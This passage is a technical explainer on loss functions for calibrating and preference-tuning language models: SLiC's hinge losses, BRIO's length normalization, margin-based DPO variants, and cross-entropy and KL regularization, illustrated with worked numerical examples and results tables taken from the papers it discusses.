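- max(0, z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The **rank loss** requires the same gap for every pair:

max(0, β − log P(y₊ | x) + log P(y₋ | x))

With β at 1, the loss is zero once the better candidate is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the worse one. Zhao and colleagues used a β of 10 for their final models, so the better candidate must be about 22,000 times as likely for the loss to reach zero. The likelihoods of whole texts often differ by large factors, so this requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

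The **margin loss** makes the required gap proportional to the difference in score:

max(0, β × (s(y₊) − s(y₋)) − log P(y₊ | x) + log P(y₋ | x))

The **list rank loss** covers all the candidates at once, and its required gap grows with the number of places between two candidates:

Σ max(0, β × (j − i) − log P(yᵢ | x) + log P(yⱼ | x)), summed over all pairs with i < j

This is BRIO's loss without its length normalization.

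The **expected reward loss** has no required gap and no β:

− Σ s(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Σ P(yₖ | x)

The fraction is candidate i's share of the candidates' total probability. The loss is therefore the negative of the expected score of a candidate drawn at random with probability proportional to its likelihood.

For the rank and margin losses, Zhao and colleagues drew pairs of candidates at random from the list. Training with these losses needs less memory than training with the list rank and expected reward losses, because it handles two candidates at a time instead of the whole list. All four losses depend only on differences between log-likelihoods, which is one reason to add a regularization term.

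### The gradient of the hinge

The first three losses have the same shape. Let g be the current gap, log P(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x), and let m be the required gap. Each pair then contributes max(0, m − g), which falls in a straight line as g grows and stays at zero once g reaches m. This shape gives the hinge loss its name. Its derivatives take only two sets of values:

| | With respect to log P(y₊ given x) | With respect to log P(y₋ given x) |
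|---|---|---|
| Gap too small (g < m) | −1 | +1 |
| Gap reached (g ≥ m) | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent raises the better candidate's log-likelihood and lowers the worse one's. The gradient with respect to these log-likelihoods has the same size whether the gap between them is 0.1 or 20 short of the required margin. Once the gap reaches the margin, the gradient is zero unless other updates shrink the gap below the margin again.

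DPO and most of its variants use a smooth logistic loss instead, whose push fades but never stops. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the gradient for one such variant, α-DPO, which sets an offset c for each pair. If u is β times the model's current gap, the strength of the push is

β × σ(c − u)

where σ is the logistic function. At the offset, the push is half its maximum. Two units beyond it, about 12% remains.

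In the α-DPO formula, β both scales the gap and multiplies the gradient, so lowering β to let the model move further from its starting point also weakens each update. In IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss and a fixed target gap of 1/(2β), lowering β strengthens the update, because the gradient is −1/β when the gap is zero. In SLiC's hinge losses, β determines only where the updates stop, and the learning rate controls their strength separately.

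### Four candidates under the four losses

Suppose a model has written four candidates for one input.

| Candidate | Score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −12 |
| B | 0.70 | −10 |
| C | 0.65 | −11 |
| D | 0.20 | −15 |

The order is A, B, C, D by score but B, C, A, D by likelihood, so the best candidate is only the third most likely. The next table shows the three hinge losses for all six pairs, with β set to 1 for the rank and list rank losses and 10 for the margin loss.

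| Pair | Current gap | Rank: required | Rank: loss | Margin: required | Margin: loss | List rank: required | List rank: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A over C | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| A over D | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B over D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C over D | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
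| Total | | | 5 | | 12 | | 6 |

The totals are on different scales, so a lower total does not indicate a better loss. The important difference is which pairs still produce a nonzero gradient.

The rank loss acts only on the two pairs in the wrong order, (A, B) and (A, C), where A should score higher. Summed over both pairs, the gradients push A up with magnitude 2 and B and C down with magnitude 1 each, and D gets no push.

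The list rank loss acts on the same two pairs, so its gradient at this point is identical. Its total is higher because it requires A to be 2 above C instead of 1. Both losses are fully satisfied under the same conditions, because if each candidate is at least 1 above the next, candidates two places apart are at least 2 apart. With the same β, the losses therefore differ only before every pair is satisfied, when the list rank loss keeps pushing distant pairs apart for longer.

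The margin loss also pushes on two pairs that are already in the right order. A is 3 above D, but their scores differ by 0.7, so the loss requires a gap of 7. C's lead over D is 0.5 too small. The net push is 3 upward on A, 1 downward on B and 2 downward on D. The pushes on C cancel, because its pair with A lowers it and its pair with D raises it. B needs a lead of only 0.5 over C, since their scores are nearly equal.

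The choice of β can matter as much as the choice of loss. If the rank loss used a β of 10, as in SLiC's final models, all six pairs would fall short and the total loss would be 50. A would get an upward push of 3 and B of 1, while C would get a downward push of 1 and D of 3. Each candidate's push would then depend only on how many candidates rank above and below it.

The expected reward loss works differently. The candidates' shares of the total probability are 9.0% for A, 66.2% for B, 24.4% for C and 0.4% for D, so the expected reward is

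0.090 × 0.90 + 0.662 × 0.70 + 0.244 × 0.65 + 0.004 × 0.20 ≈ 0.70

and the loss is −0.70. The push on each candidate's log-likelihood is its share multiplied by the difference between its score and this average.

| Candidate | Share | Score minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | +0.196 | +0.018 |
| B | 0.662 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| C | 0.244 | −0.054 | −0.013 |
| D | 0.004 | −0.504 | −0.002 |

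A higher learning rate can make up for the small size of these numbers, but it doesn't change their proportions. D is by far the worst candidate, yet it receives a weak push because it is already unlikely. The same effect slows learning from good candidates that are unlikely under the model. If A's log-likelihood were −15 instead of −12, its push would be about 17 times weaker, whereas the rank loss would still push it up at full strength. The expected reward loss reaches its minimum when A has all of the probability, so it sets no lasting order among B, C and D.

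### Raw and length-normalized likelihood

SLiC's losses use the raw log-likelihood, which tends to be lower for longer texts. In BRIO, Liu and colleagues replaced it with

f(y) = log P(y | x) / |y|^α

where |y| is the candidate's length and α controls the strength of the correction. They set α to the value that the original model used for beam search, which was 2.0 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 for XSUM.

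If two candidates each have an average log-probability of −0.25 per token, the one with 40 tokens has a log-likelihood of −10 and the one with 60 tokens has a log-likelihood of −15.

| α | 40 tokens | 60 tokens | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw) | −10 | −15 | Shorter text |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Neither |
| 2 | −0.00625 | −0.00417 | Longer text |

An α of 2 therefore turns the disadvantage of length into an advantage. If the longer candidate is the better one, under a raw rank loss with β at 1 it starts 5 behind and must end up at least 1 ahead. Under BRIO's loss with α at 2, it already leads by about 0.002, twice the gap that the CNN/DailyMail setting requires between neighbors in the list.

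The required gap was 0.001 per position for CNN/DailyMail and 0.1 for XSUM, but this hundredfold difference mostly reflects how the log-likelihoods are normalized. For two 50-token texts with α at 2, a normalized gap of 0.001 corresponds to 2.5 in raw log-likelihood. For two 25-token texts with α at 0.6, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.7. A developer who changes α therefore has to tune the gap again.

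Normalization also divides the gradient with respect to each log-likelihood by |y|^α, so with α = 2 the gradient for the 40-token candidate is 2.25 times as large as the gradient for the 60-token one. Without normalization, the two gradients of the hinge loss have the same magnitude.

Both papers sensibly train the same quantity that the search will use to compare texts. BRIO's models use length normalization in beam search, while SLiC's final models do not. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the search could safely omit length normalization by measuring the average change in combined ROUGE relative to the fine-tuned model with it.

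| Model | Search without normalization | Search with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | −5.15% | 0% |
| Calibrated | +3.31% | +3.42% |

Removing length normalization lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.74 to 39.37, but lowered the calibrated model's only from 46.49 to 46.44. Training on raw likelihoods apparently corrected most of the length bias that normalization usually offsets.

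This correction could have the side effect of lengthening outputs when a model is trained on human preferences. If people usually prefer the longer text in a pair, a loss without length normalization has to raise the likelihood of long texts further to rank them above short ones. This may have contributed to the longer summaries in SLiC-HF, although a preference for longer texts would encourage length under any loss. Some later methods normalize by length again, including α-DPO, whose gap also excludes the starting model's likelihoods.

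### The 2022 comparison of losses

For each loss, with tuned settings, the table gives ROUGE-1 on the four summarization datasets and the relative gain in combined ROUGE.

| Loss | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM | RedditTIFU-long | SAMSum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| Rank | 46.73 | 48.11 | 30.34 | 55.19 | 4.27% |
| Margin | 46.11 | 47.62 | 30.84 | 54.58 | 3.63% |
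| List rank | 46.62 | 47.93 | 30.87 | 54.56 | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | 46.49 | 47.77 | 30.99 | 54.42 | 3.47% |

All four losses clearly gave better results than fine-tuning alone, and the worst achieved 81% of the best one's gain. The rank loss did best on three datasets but worst on the Reddit stories. It beat expected reward by about 0.26 points of combined ROUGE, and SAMSum, which has only 818 validation examples, contributed most to that lead.

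Other parts of the same results table help show how reliable this order is. In one of them, where Zhao and colleagues did not tune the rank loss's settings, its gain is only 4.06%. The scores on CNN/DailyMail, XSUM and SAMSum are identical in both parts of the table, so the whole difference comes from the Reddit stories, where ROUGE-1 was 29.96 with fixed settings and 30.34 with tuned ones. Tuning on that one dataset therefore raised the gain by 0.21 percentage points, a third of the rank loss's lead over the margin loss.

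The expected reward loss varied more. It appears four times with the same candidates, similarity score, cross-entropy term and method of choosing the checkpoint, with gains of 3.20%, 3.47%, 3.70% and 3.96%. Only the learning rate and other background settings can account for the differences, and the run with the tuned learning rate wasn't the best of the four. The 0.76-point range is wider than the rank loss's lead over the margin loss (0.64) and nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst losses (0.80).

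Both results for the rank loss are higher than all four for expected reward, which is some evidence for preferring the rank loss. The other three losses could easily change order with different settings. The rank loss also uses little memory and needs only a ranking of the outputs, so it is a reasonable default even if its lead is partly luck.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the size of the gaps between candidates' similarity scores did not help to raise ROUGE, the outcome measure. They concluded more broadly that the relative order of candidates matters more than the absolute values of their scores. But the margin loss took its gaps from the similarity of decoder states, a score that can order candidates well even if its differences are not proportional to differences in quality. A more meaningful gap might still help a model write text that satisfies people.

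### Where a gap size can come from

An ordinary human comparison records only which text is better. A choice between two nearly equal summaries gets the same label as one between a good summary and nonsense. The rank loss needs only this label, but the margin and expected reward losses need numerical scores from another source.

People can directly rate the quality of a text or how much better it is than another. SLiC-HF's comparisons come from a project that also collected quality ratings on a seven-point scale for some of its Reddit summaries. For Llama 2, Meta had annotators mark each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta subtracted a margin based on this rating when training the reward model, which made the model more accurate at judging helpfulness. However, two annotators who agree on which text is better may use the scale differently.

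A reward model can estimate a gap for any pair by subtracting one score from the other. But if the model is trained on plain comparisons, the gap reflects how consistently people choose one text, not how much better they think it is. Under its training objective, the best-fitting gap is 0.4 for a 60% preference, 4.6 for a 99% preference, and infinite if every annotator agrees. If two summaries are identical except for an obvious typo, almost everyone will choose the clean one, so the gap will be large even though the difference is minor.

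*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler question for annotators, who see two comparisons and say which preference is stronger. The model's current gap for the weaker preference then becomes the required gap for the stronger one. In the four-candidate example, an annotator would probably judge the preference for A over D to be stronger than the preference for B over C. The gap between B and C is 1, so A should be at least 1 above D. The method caps these gaps because the training loss became unstable without a limit.

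They tested the idea by adding it to DPO, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and labels derived from AI ratings in UltraFeedback. The version that weighted all preferences equally identified the better answer about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest baseline. It also beat a version of DPO that used the differences between ratings as margins. But a version that drew pairs of preferences at random, so that strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger of the two, produced better answers. Learning to separate close pairs can therefore come at the expense of clear ones, which seem to matter more for generation. When a language model supplied the labels instead, only the quality of the generated answers improved.

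### Three ways to build the gap into the loss

Three papers from 2024 challenge the conclusion that order alone is enough, all by modifying DPO. DPO trains the gap between two texts' log-likelihood ratios, each measured relative to the starting model.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from this gap before applying the logistic loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the general form as

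loss = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋) − offset)

where r is whatever reward the method derives from the model's likelihoods. With an offset of zero and DPO's own r, this is ordinary DPO. Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the difference in score, which is a smooth relative of SLiC's margin loss with one important twist. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so for close pairs the offset lowers the target instead of raising it.

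*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) changes the label instead. DPO's loss implicitly sets a target of 100% for the probability that the better text wins. The paper replaces this target with σ(γ × d), where d is the difference in quality rating and γ is a scaling constant. If γ is 1/3, a difference of 9 points on a ten-point scale gives a target of 95%, and a difference of 3 gives 73%. The loss is lowest when the model's gap equals γ × d, so training shrinks the gap if it grows beyond that, whereas a hinge loss would only stop widening it.

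Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Forget Your Reward Values*, start from a derivation that shows how the reward drops out of the rank loss. Suppose a model maximizes expected reward plus γ times its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability. At the optimum,

r(x, y) = γ log P(y | x) + γ log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the same for every text written for that input. Substituting this into a hinge loss for training a reward model cancels Z and leaves SLiC's rank loss, with no reward values in it. The derivation of DPO has the same structure but uses the KL divergence from the starting model instead of entropy.

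Their value-based calibration keeps the reward. For each pair it minimizes

(γ × (c₁ − c₂) − (r₁ − r₂) / σₓ)²

Here c is the change in a text's log-likelihood since the starting model, r is its reward, and σₓ is the standard deviation of the rewards of all the candidates for the input. When the loss is zero, the differences in c between texts are proportional to the differences in r. For example, if three texts have rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9, a loss based only on order can leave the second text's likelihood closer to the first's than to the third's, even though the second and third texts are almost equally good.

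The next table applies each design to three pairs from the four-candidate example.

| Pair | Score difference | SLiC margin loss (β = 10): gap | Offset DPO: offset | Margin matching (γ = 5): target probability | Value-based calibration: standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.05 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 56% | 0.20 |
| A over B | 0.20 | 2 | −1.61 | 73% | 0.78 |
| A over D | 0.70 | 7 | −0.36 | 97% | 2.74 |

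Every design aims for a larger separation when the scores are further apart, but the three DPO-style methods measure that separation as a change from the starting model. If value-based calibration started from the likelihoods in the example with γ at 0.5, its ideal result would raise A by 1.56 relative to B. A began 2 behind, so it would still be less likely than B. By contrast, SLiC's margin loss would not reach zero until A was 2 ahead.

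### What the three papers found

Amini and colleagues first trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive movie reviews. They compared methods by the reward from a sentiment classifier and the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. A good method achieves high reward with little divergence. With 10,000 pairs, offset DPO averaged a reward of 0.89 at a divergence of 19, compared with 0.86 at 32 for ordinary DPO and 0.85 at 209 for SLiC-HF with a fixed gap of 1. With 5,000 pairs, the rewards were 0.76, 0.72 and 0.71, in the same order.

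On their reward scale, negative reviews score below 0.5 and positive ones above 1.5, so two reviews with opposite sentiment always differ by more than 1 and have a small positive offset. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by less than 0.5 and have a negative offset. The loss therefore puts less weight on separating reviews with the same sentiment. Using the difference itself, which is never negative, as the offset also beat DPO, but it needed a divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm. A substantial part of the benefit may thus come from requiring less separation between close pairs.

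The evidence on summaries is weaker. A 6-billion-parameter model was trained with offset DPO on Reddit summaries with human ratings, and GPT-4 compared its summaries of 100 posts with those of a DPO model. Offset DPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures, an average of 53.6%. Only the 62% is clearly above chance.

Kim and colleagues used two datasets. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of each answer, and SHP has Reddit users' votes on replies to posts. The table gives scores on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

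| Model | Data | Starting model | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are small with GPT-4's ratings but substantial with the noisier votes, where DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before training. A control experiment suggests that the gap sizes matter, not just the softer labels. When Kim and colleagues lowered every target on UltraFeedback by the same amount, the 7B model scored 7.12, below ordinary DPO.

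A much simpler way to use gap sizes is to remove close pairs before training. In another experiment, they trained the 7B model with ordinary DPO on SHP after removing pairs whose vote scores differed by 5 or less. This kept 57% of the data and raised the score from 6.49 to 7.08, about 80% of the gain from margin matching. On UltraFeedback, removing close pairs lowered the score from 7.40 to 7.07 or less. Filtering therefore appears to help when the labels on close pairs are unreliable and to waste data otherwise.

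Mao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries, using a reward model to score the candidates. GPT-4 preferred value-based calibration to DPO by 6.5 percentage points on dialogues and 20.9 on summaries. In a blind comparison on a small sample, two doctoral students favored value-based calibration by 37.5% to 30.5% on dialogues, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 45.5% to 28.5% on summaries. The advantage was larger on summaries, where the reward model was also more accurate (73.3% against 67.8% on dialogues), as one would expect if the method depends on the reward values.

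Value-based calibration differs from DPO by using a squared loss, adjusting for the spread of rewards and giving more weight to pairs with large errors. Comparing it with IPO is more informative because IPO also uses a squared loss on log-likelihood ratios, but with the same target gap for every pair. A public reward model rated value-based calibration above IPO in 60.4% of dialogues and 59.1% of summaries. However, the two methods also weight pairs differently, and evaluation with a reward model favors a method that learns from reward values.

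The three papers give fair evidence that using gap sizes can improve on DPO, but weaker evidence that it would improve on SLiC's rank loss. DPO keeps pushing a pair apart however large its gap already is. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the DPO model's gaps rose sharply in the third pass through the data while its MT-bench score fell. Margin matching prevented this by setting a finite target. The rank loss is a hinge that already stops pushing once the gap reaches a set margin, so it may provide part of the same benefit without any ratings.

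### How much to push on close pairs

Recent methods disagree about what to do with pairs of similar quality. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that close pairs are the most informative and should receive a stronger signal, while obvious ones should receive a weaker one to prevent overfitting. The method trains a reward model, measures each pair's gap h and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

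σ(c × h) / σ(h)

The factor c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If the reward model is accurate, this weighting changes DPO's target gap from h to c × h. For example, if c were 2 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.5 for a gap of 4, the targets would be 1 and 2. The larger target would then be twice the smaller one, instead of eight times.

On Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β for each batch of pairs. It won by about 5 percentage points at standard sampling temperatures and by 11.3 when sampling was more random. Most of the improvement came from strengthening the close pairs, but Rho cautions that strengthening them too much can make the model fit noise.

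Offset DPO also compresses large differences, since the logarithm grows slowly, but it relaxes the requirement on close pairs, while Rho's method tightens it. Both methods have reported gains over DPO, so neither policy is right for all data. Which one works better probably depends on how reliable the labels are. The model can learn a new distinction from a close pair if the label is correct, but nothing useful if the label is arbitrary. The SHP filtering results fit this explanation.

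Not every adaptive margin measures quality. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds a margin to DPO that depends on the starting model's probabilities:

margin = γ × (1 / P_start(y₊ | x) + 1 / P_start(y₋ | x))

This margin is large when the starting model assigns the texts low likelihoods, regardless of how much they differ in quality. If the likelihoods in the four-candidate example came from the starting model, the margin for C over D would be 18 times the margin for A over B, almost entirely because D is so unlikely. The margin can be used with human comparisons that have no ratings, but it can't show how much better one text is than another, which is the information those comparisons lack.

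A developer with ratings or reward scores can use the test described earlier for similarity scores to check the labels on close pairs. If those labels are reliable, the close pairs are worth keeping, and the developer can do a short training run to see whether a margin loss works better than a loss with a fixed gap.

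## Cross-entropy and KL terms that hold the model near its starting point

A calibration loss controls only the gaps between candidates' log-likelihoods. In the rail-delay example, "Trains run late" and "Trains run early" share their first two tokens, so the probabilities of those tokens cancel when the loss subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. The whole gap of 3.69 comes from the last token. If the probability of "Trains" as the first word fell from 0.5 to 0.001, both log-likelihoods would fall by 6.2 and no calibration loss would change. But the model would almost never begin its summary with "Trains", and the loss does not determine which words would replace it.

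Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, describes a broader form of this problem called over-optimization, in which training too much on one reward makes a model worse on inputs unlike its training data. A regularization term limits both problems by penalizing departures from the starting model or from texts known to be acceptable.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

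KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose only two tokens can follow "Trains run", and the starting model gives 0.8 to "late" and 0.2 to "early". If the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, its divergence from the starting model is

0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.2) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 = 0.1047

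KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is called the reverse KL when the trained model comes first and the forward KL when the starting model comes first.

| Trained model: late, early | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.181 | 0.429 |

The last row shows the main difference between forward and reverse KL. When the trained model almost never produces a token that the starting model produced a fifth of the time, forward KL is high but reverse KL is only moderate.

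### SLiC's two terms

In the 2022 SLiC experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared two regularization terms. Let ȳ be the reference text and ȳₜ its token at position t. The cross-entropy term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

cross-entropy = − Σ log P(ȳₜ | x, ȳ₁ … ȳₜ₋₁), summed over positions t

The KL term compares the model with its starting point at the same positions:

KL = Σ Σ Pₜ(v) × log(Pₜ(v) / P_start,ₜ(v)), summed over positions t and tokens v

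Here Pₜ(v) is the probability of token v after the first t − 1 tokens of the reference. The formula in the paper includes only the reference token's term from the inner sum. This is presumably shorthand, because minimizing that term alone would move the reference token's probability toward 37% of its starting value, and so push the model away from the references.

The two terms can pull the model in opposite directions. Suppose the next token in the reference is "late" and the starting model gives it a probability of 0.8. The cross-entropy is then 0.22 and the KL is 0. If training raises the probability to 1, the cross-entropy falls to 0 and the KL rises to 0.22. Cross-entropy therefore keeps the model near the reference texts, and keeps it near the starting model only because fine-tuning has already fitted the starting model to the same texts.

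### Where reinforcement learning measures the divergence

Both SLiC terms are computed only on reference texts. RLHF instead penalizes the reverse KL on texts that the model generates. An exact value would require a sum over every possible text, so developers estimate it from samples of the current model's output, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains. The simplest estimate is a sampled text's log-likelihood under the current model minus its log-likelihood under the starting model. If these are −20 and −26, the estimate from that text is 6.

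SLiC's KL term takes less compute than the RLHF penalty because it needs no new text during training, and it gives the exact divergence at each position. But it compares the model with its starting point only on prefixes of reference texts. If a calibrated model starts to repeat a phrase, the KL term doesn't measure what the model does after the repetition, because no reference contains one. The RLHF penalty would measure this as soon as the model generated such a text.

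### How much the terms added

Zhao and colleagues trained three models with the rank loss, keeping the learning rate and β fixed. The table gives ROUGE-1 for each dataset and the relative gain in combined ROUGE over the fine-tuned model.

| Regularization | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM | RedditTIFU-long | SAMSum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.54 | 47.51 | 30.73 | 55.07 | 3.48% |
| Cross-entropy | 46.73 | 48.11 | 29.96 | 55.19 | 4.06% |
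| KL | 46.80 | 47.96 | 30.73 | 54.87 | 4.09% |

About 85% of the gain remained without any regularization, and the cross-entropy and KL terms performed practically equally. The 0.6 percentage points lost without regularization correspond to about 0.2 points of combined ROUGE, which is less than the variation among four runs of the expected reward loss that differed only in background settings.

The Reddit column probably contains a copying error. The models trained without regularization and with KL have identical ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 (9.68) and ROUGE-L (24.05) scores on Reddit, although their scores differ on every other dataset. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match on all three scores to two decimal places. The reported gains include the repeated scores; without Reddit, the average gain works out to 2.4% with no regularization, 3.3% with cross-entropy and 3.1% with KL. Training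 without regularization still gives about three-quarters of the gain, and the two terms still perform similarly.

For their final models, Zhao and colleagues chose the rank loss with the KL term and set β to 10. They tuned only the learning rate and fixed its product with the regularization weight λ at 0.00001. Five of the eight datasets used a learning rate of 0.00001, so λ was 1. SAMSum and WebNLG used a rate ten times lower, so λ was 10. Tuning the learning rate therefore also changed the balance between the two losses. In plain gradient descent, a lower rate shrinks the ranking part of each update, while the higher λ keeps the regularization part the same size.

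### Cross-entropy in SLiC-HF

For human preferences, Zhao and colleagues switched to cross-entropy. The SLiC-HF loss is

max(0, β − log P(y₊ | x) + log P(y₋ | x)) − λ × log P(target | x)

with β at 1. Since the two terms had performed alike, they chose the simpler one, which does not need a second copy of the model. The KL term has to know the starting model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. SLiC's vocabulary had 96,000 tokens, so storing these values in advance would take 4.8 million numbers for a 50-token reference. Keeping the starting model in memory is more practical, but at two bytes per parameter a copy of an 11-billion-parameter model takes 22 GB.

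The target does not have to be a reference summary. Zhao and colleagues also tried the highest-ranked of the model's own 8 candidates.

| Judge that ranked the candidates | Cross-entropy target | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Reference summary | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| Reward model | Best candidate | 38.6 | 83.52% |
| Ranking model | Reference summary | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| Ranking model | Best candidate | 37.5 | 85.51% |

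One judge rated the best candidate slightly better as a target and the other rated it slightly worse, so the choice hardly matters. This is useful because Zhao and colleagues had listed the need for high-quality references as a limitation of the original method. With human preferences and best-candidate targets, calibration needs references only to train the starting model. The model that crowd workers chose 73% of the time in the four-way comparison used best-candidate targets.

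Further fine-tuning on the best candidates had raised the win rate by about 20 points on its own, but using the same texts as targets during calibration added nothing. The choice of target also had little effect on the wording. ROUGE-1 was 0.2 points lower for models with reference targets, with either judge, even though those targets should have kept the models closer to the references. The cross-entropy term probably had very little effect.

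Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied the weight of this term on the same Reddit data a few months later.

| Weight λ | Win rate, PaLM 2-L | Win rate, ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.34% | 90.15% |
| 0.5 | 67.64% | 90.45% |
| 5 | 67.79% | 90.25% |
| 50 | 67.84% | 90.83% |
| 500 | 67.44% | 90.06% |

They saw no significant improvement and dropped the term. The result for a weight of 500 is odd, because such a large weight should have held the model close to its starting point, and the starting model in SLiC-HF won only 45% of comparisons. The weight may not have had the scale that the formula implies, so the row for zero is the most informative. It shows that a pair loss without regularization can train a good summarizer.

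### BRIO's weight sweep

In BRIO, Liu and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by an adjustable weight and left the cross-entropy loss unscaled. They tested a range of weights on CNN/DailyMail.

| Weight of the ranking loss | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 | 21.17 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 | 22.17 |
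| Ranking loss only | 47.28 | 22.93 |

The last row is not comparable with the others. Liu and colleagues report that the model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate text, so they used it to choose among summaries that BART had written. For the other models, results improved up to a weight of 100 and then got worse. Models trained with higher weights also reached their best result sooner, in less than one pass through the training data.

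BRIO's length normalization shrinks the gradient of its ranking loss, so the loss has less influence than its weight of 100 suggests. That weight nominally corresponds to a λ of 0.01, far below SLiC's values of 1 to 10. For a 50-token summary with α = 2, one misordered pair produces a gradient of magnitude 100 / 50² = 0.04 on a candidate's raw log-likelihood. Even if a candidate is misordered against all 15 others, the total is only 0.6, compared with 1 for the cross-entropy gradient on the reference's log-likelihood.

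On XSUM, Liu and colleagues also used a weight of 100, but with α at 0.6. For a 25-token summary, this gives one pair a strength of 14.5, about 360 times as much. The model still generated good summaries, and ROUGE-1 rose from 47.46 to 49.07. The best weight therefore doesn't transfer to another length correction, let alone another method. The XSUM result also implies that a relatively weak cross-entropy term can be enough to preserve generation.

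### Why BRIO needed the term and SLiC hardly did

SLiC kept most of its gain without regularization, but BRIO could not generate text without it. Neither paper tests why, but several differences between the methods could contribute.

Length normalization can make the loss push on the opening that two candidates share. With raw likelihoods the shared opening cancels out of the loss, but with normalization it cancels only if the candidates have the same length. Suppose the better text has 60 tokens, the worse one has 40 and the length exponent α is 2. The loss pushes each token of the better text up with a strength of 1/3,600 and each token of the worse one down with a strength of 1/1,600. Tokens in the shared opening receive both pushes, so the loss pushes them down overall, even though they belong to the better text. If the shorter text is better, the net push is upward. The two effects balance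 only if longer and shorter candidates are ranked higher about equally often.

The two losses also differ in how strongly they push candidates' likelihoods apart. BRIO's list loss acts on all 120 pairs among 16 candidates and requires a likelihood gap up to 15 times the one between neighbors in the ranking, whereas SLiC's rank loss uses a single fixed gap. SLiC also used ordinary beam search, whose candidates tend to share long stretches of text, and raising one candidate's likelihood while lowering another's cancels out over the text they share. BRIO used diverse beam search, which produces candidates with less overlap.

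The two models also had different purposes. Zhao and colleagues judged their unregularized model by the text it generated. Liu and colleagues used their ranking-only model to score existing summaries and presumably chose its settings for that task. They give no ROUGE score for the summaries it generated, so it isn't clear how badly generation failed or whether a shorter training run would have avoided the problem.

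Regularization is therefore not essential for a short calibration run with a raw pair loss, but it is an easy precaution. The cross-entropy term requires one extra text per input and no extra model, and a moderate weight did no noticeable harm in any of these experiments.

### From a KL penalty to the DPO loss

DPO has no separate regularization term. It builds the KL penalty into the score that it uses to compare texts. The derivation, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues set out, starts from the objective of RLHF. For each input x, the aim is to find the model π that maximizes

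E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where E is the average over texts y that π writes, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence combines the two parts into one average:

−β × E[log(π(y | x) / (π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)))]

The denominator becomes a probability distribution if it is divided by its sum over all texts, Z(x). Call this distribution π_best:

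π_best(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals −β × KL(π ‖ π_best) + β log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimal model is π_best.

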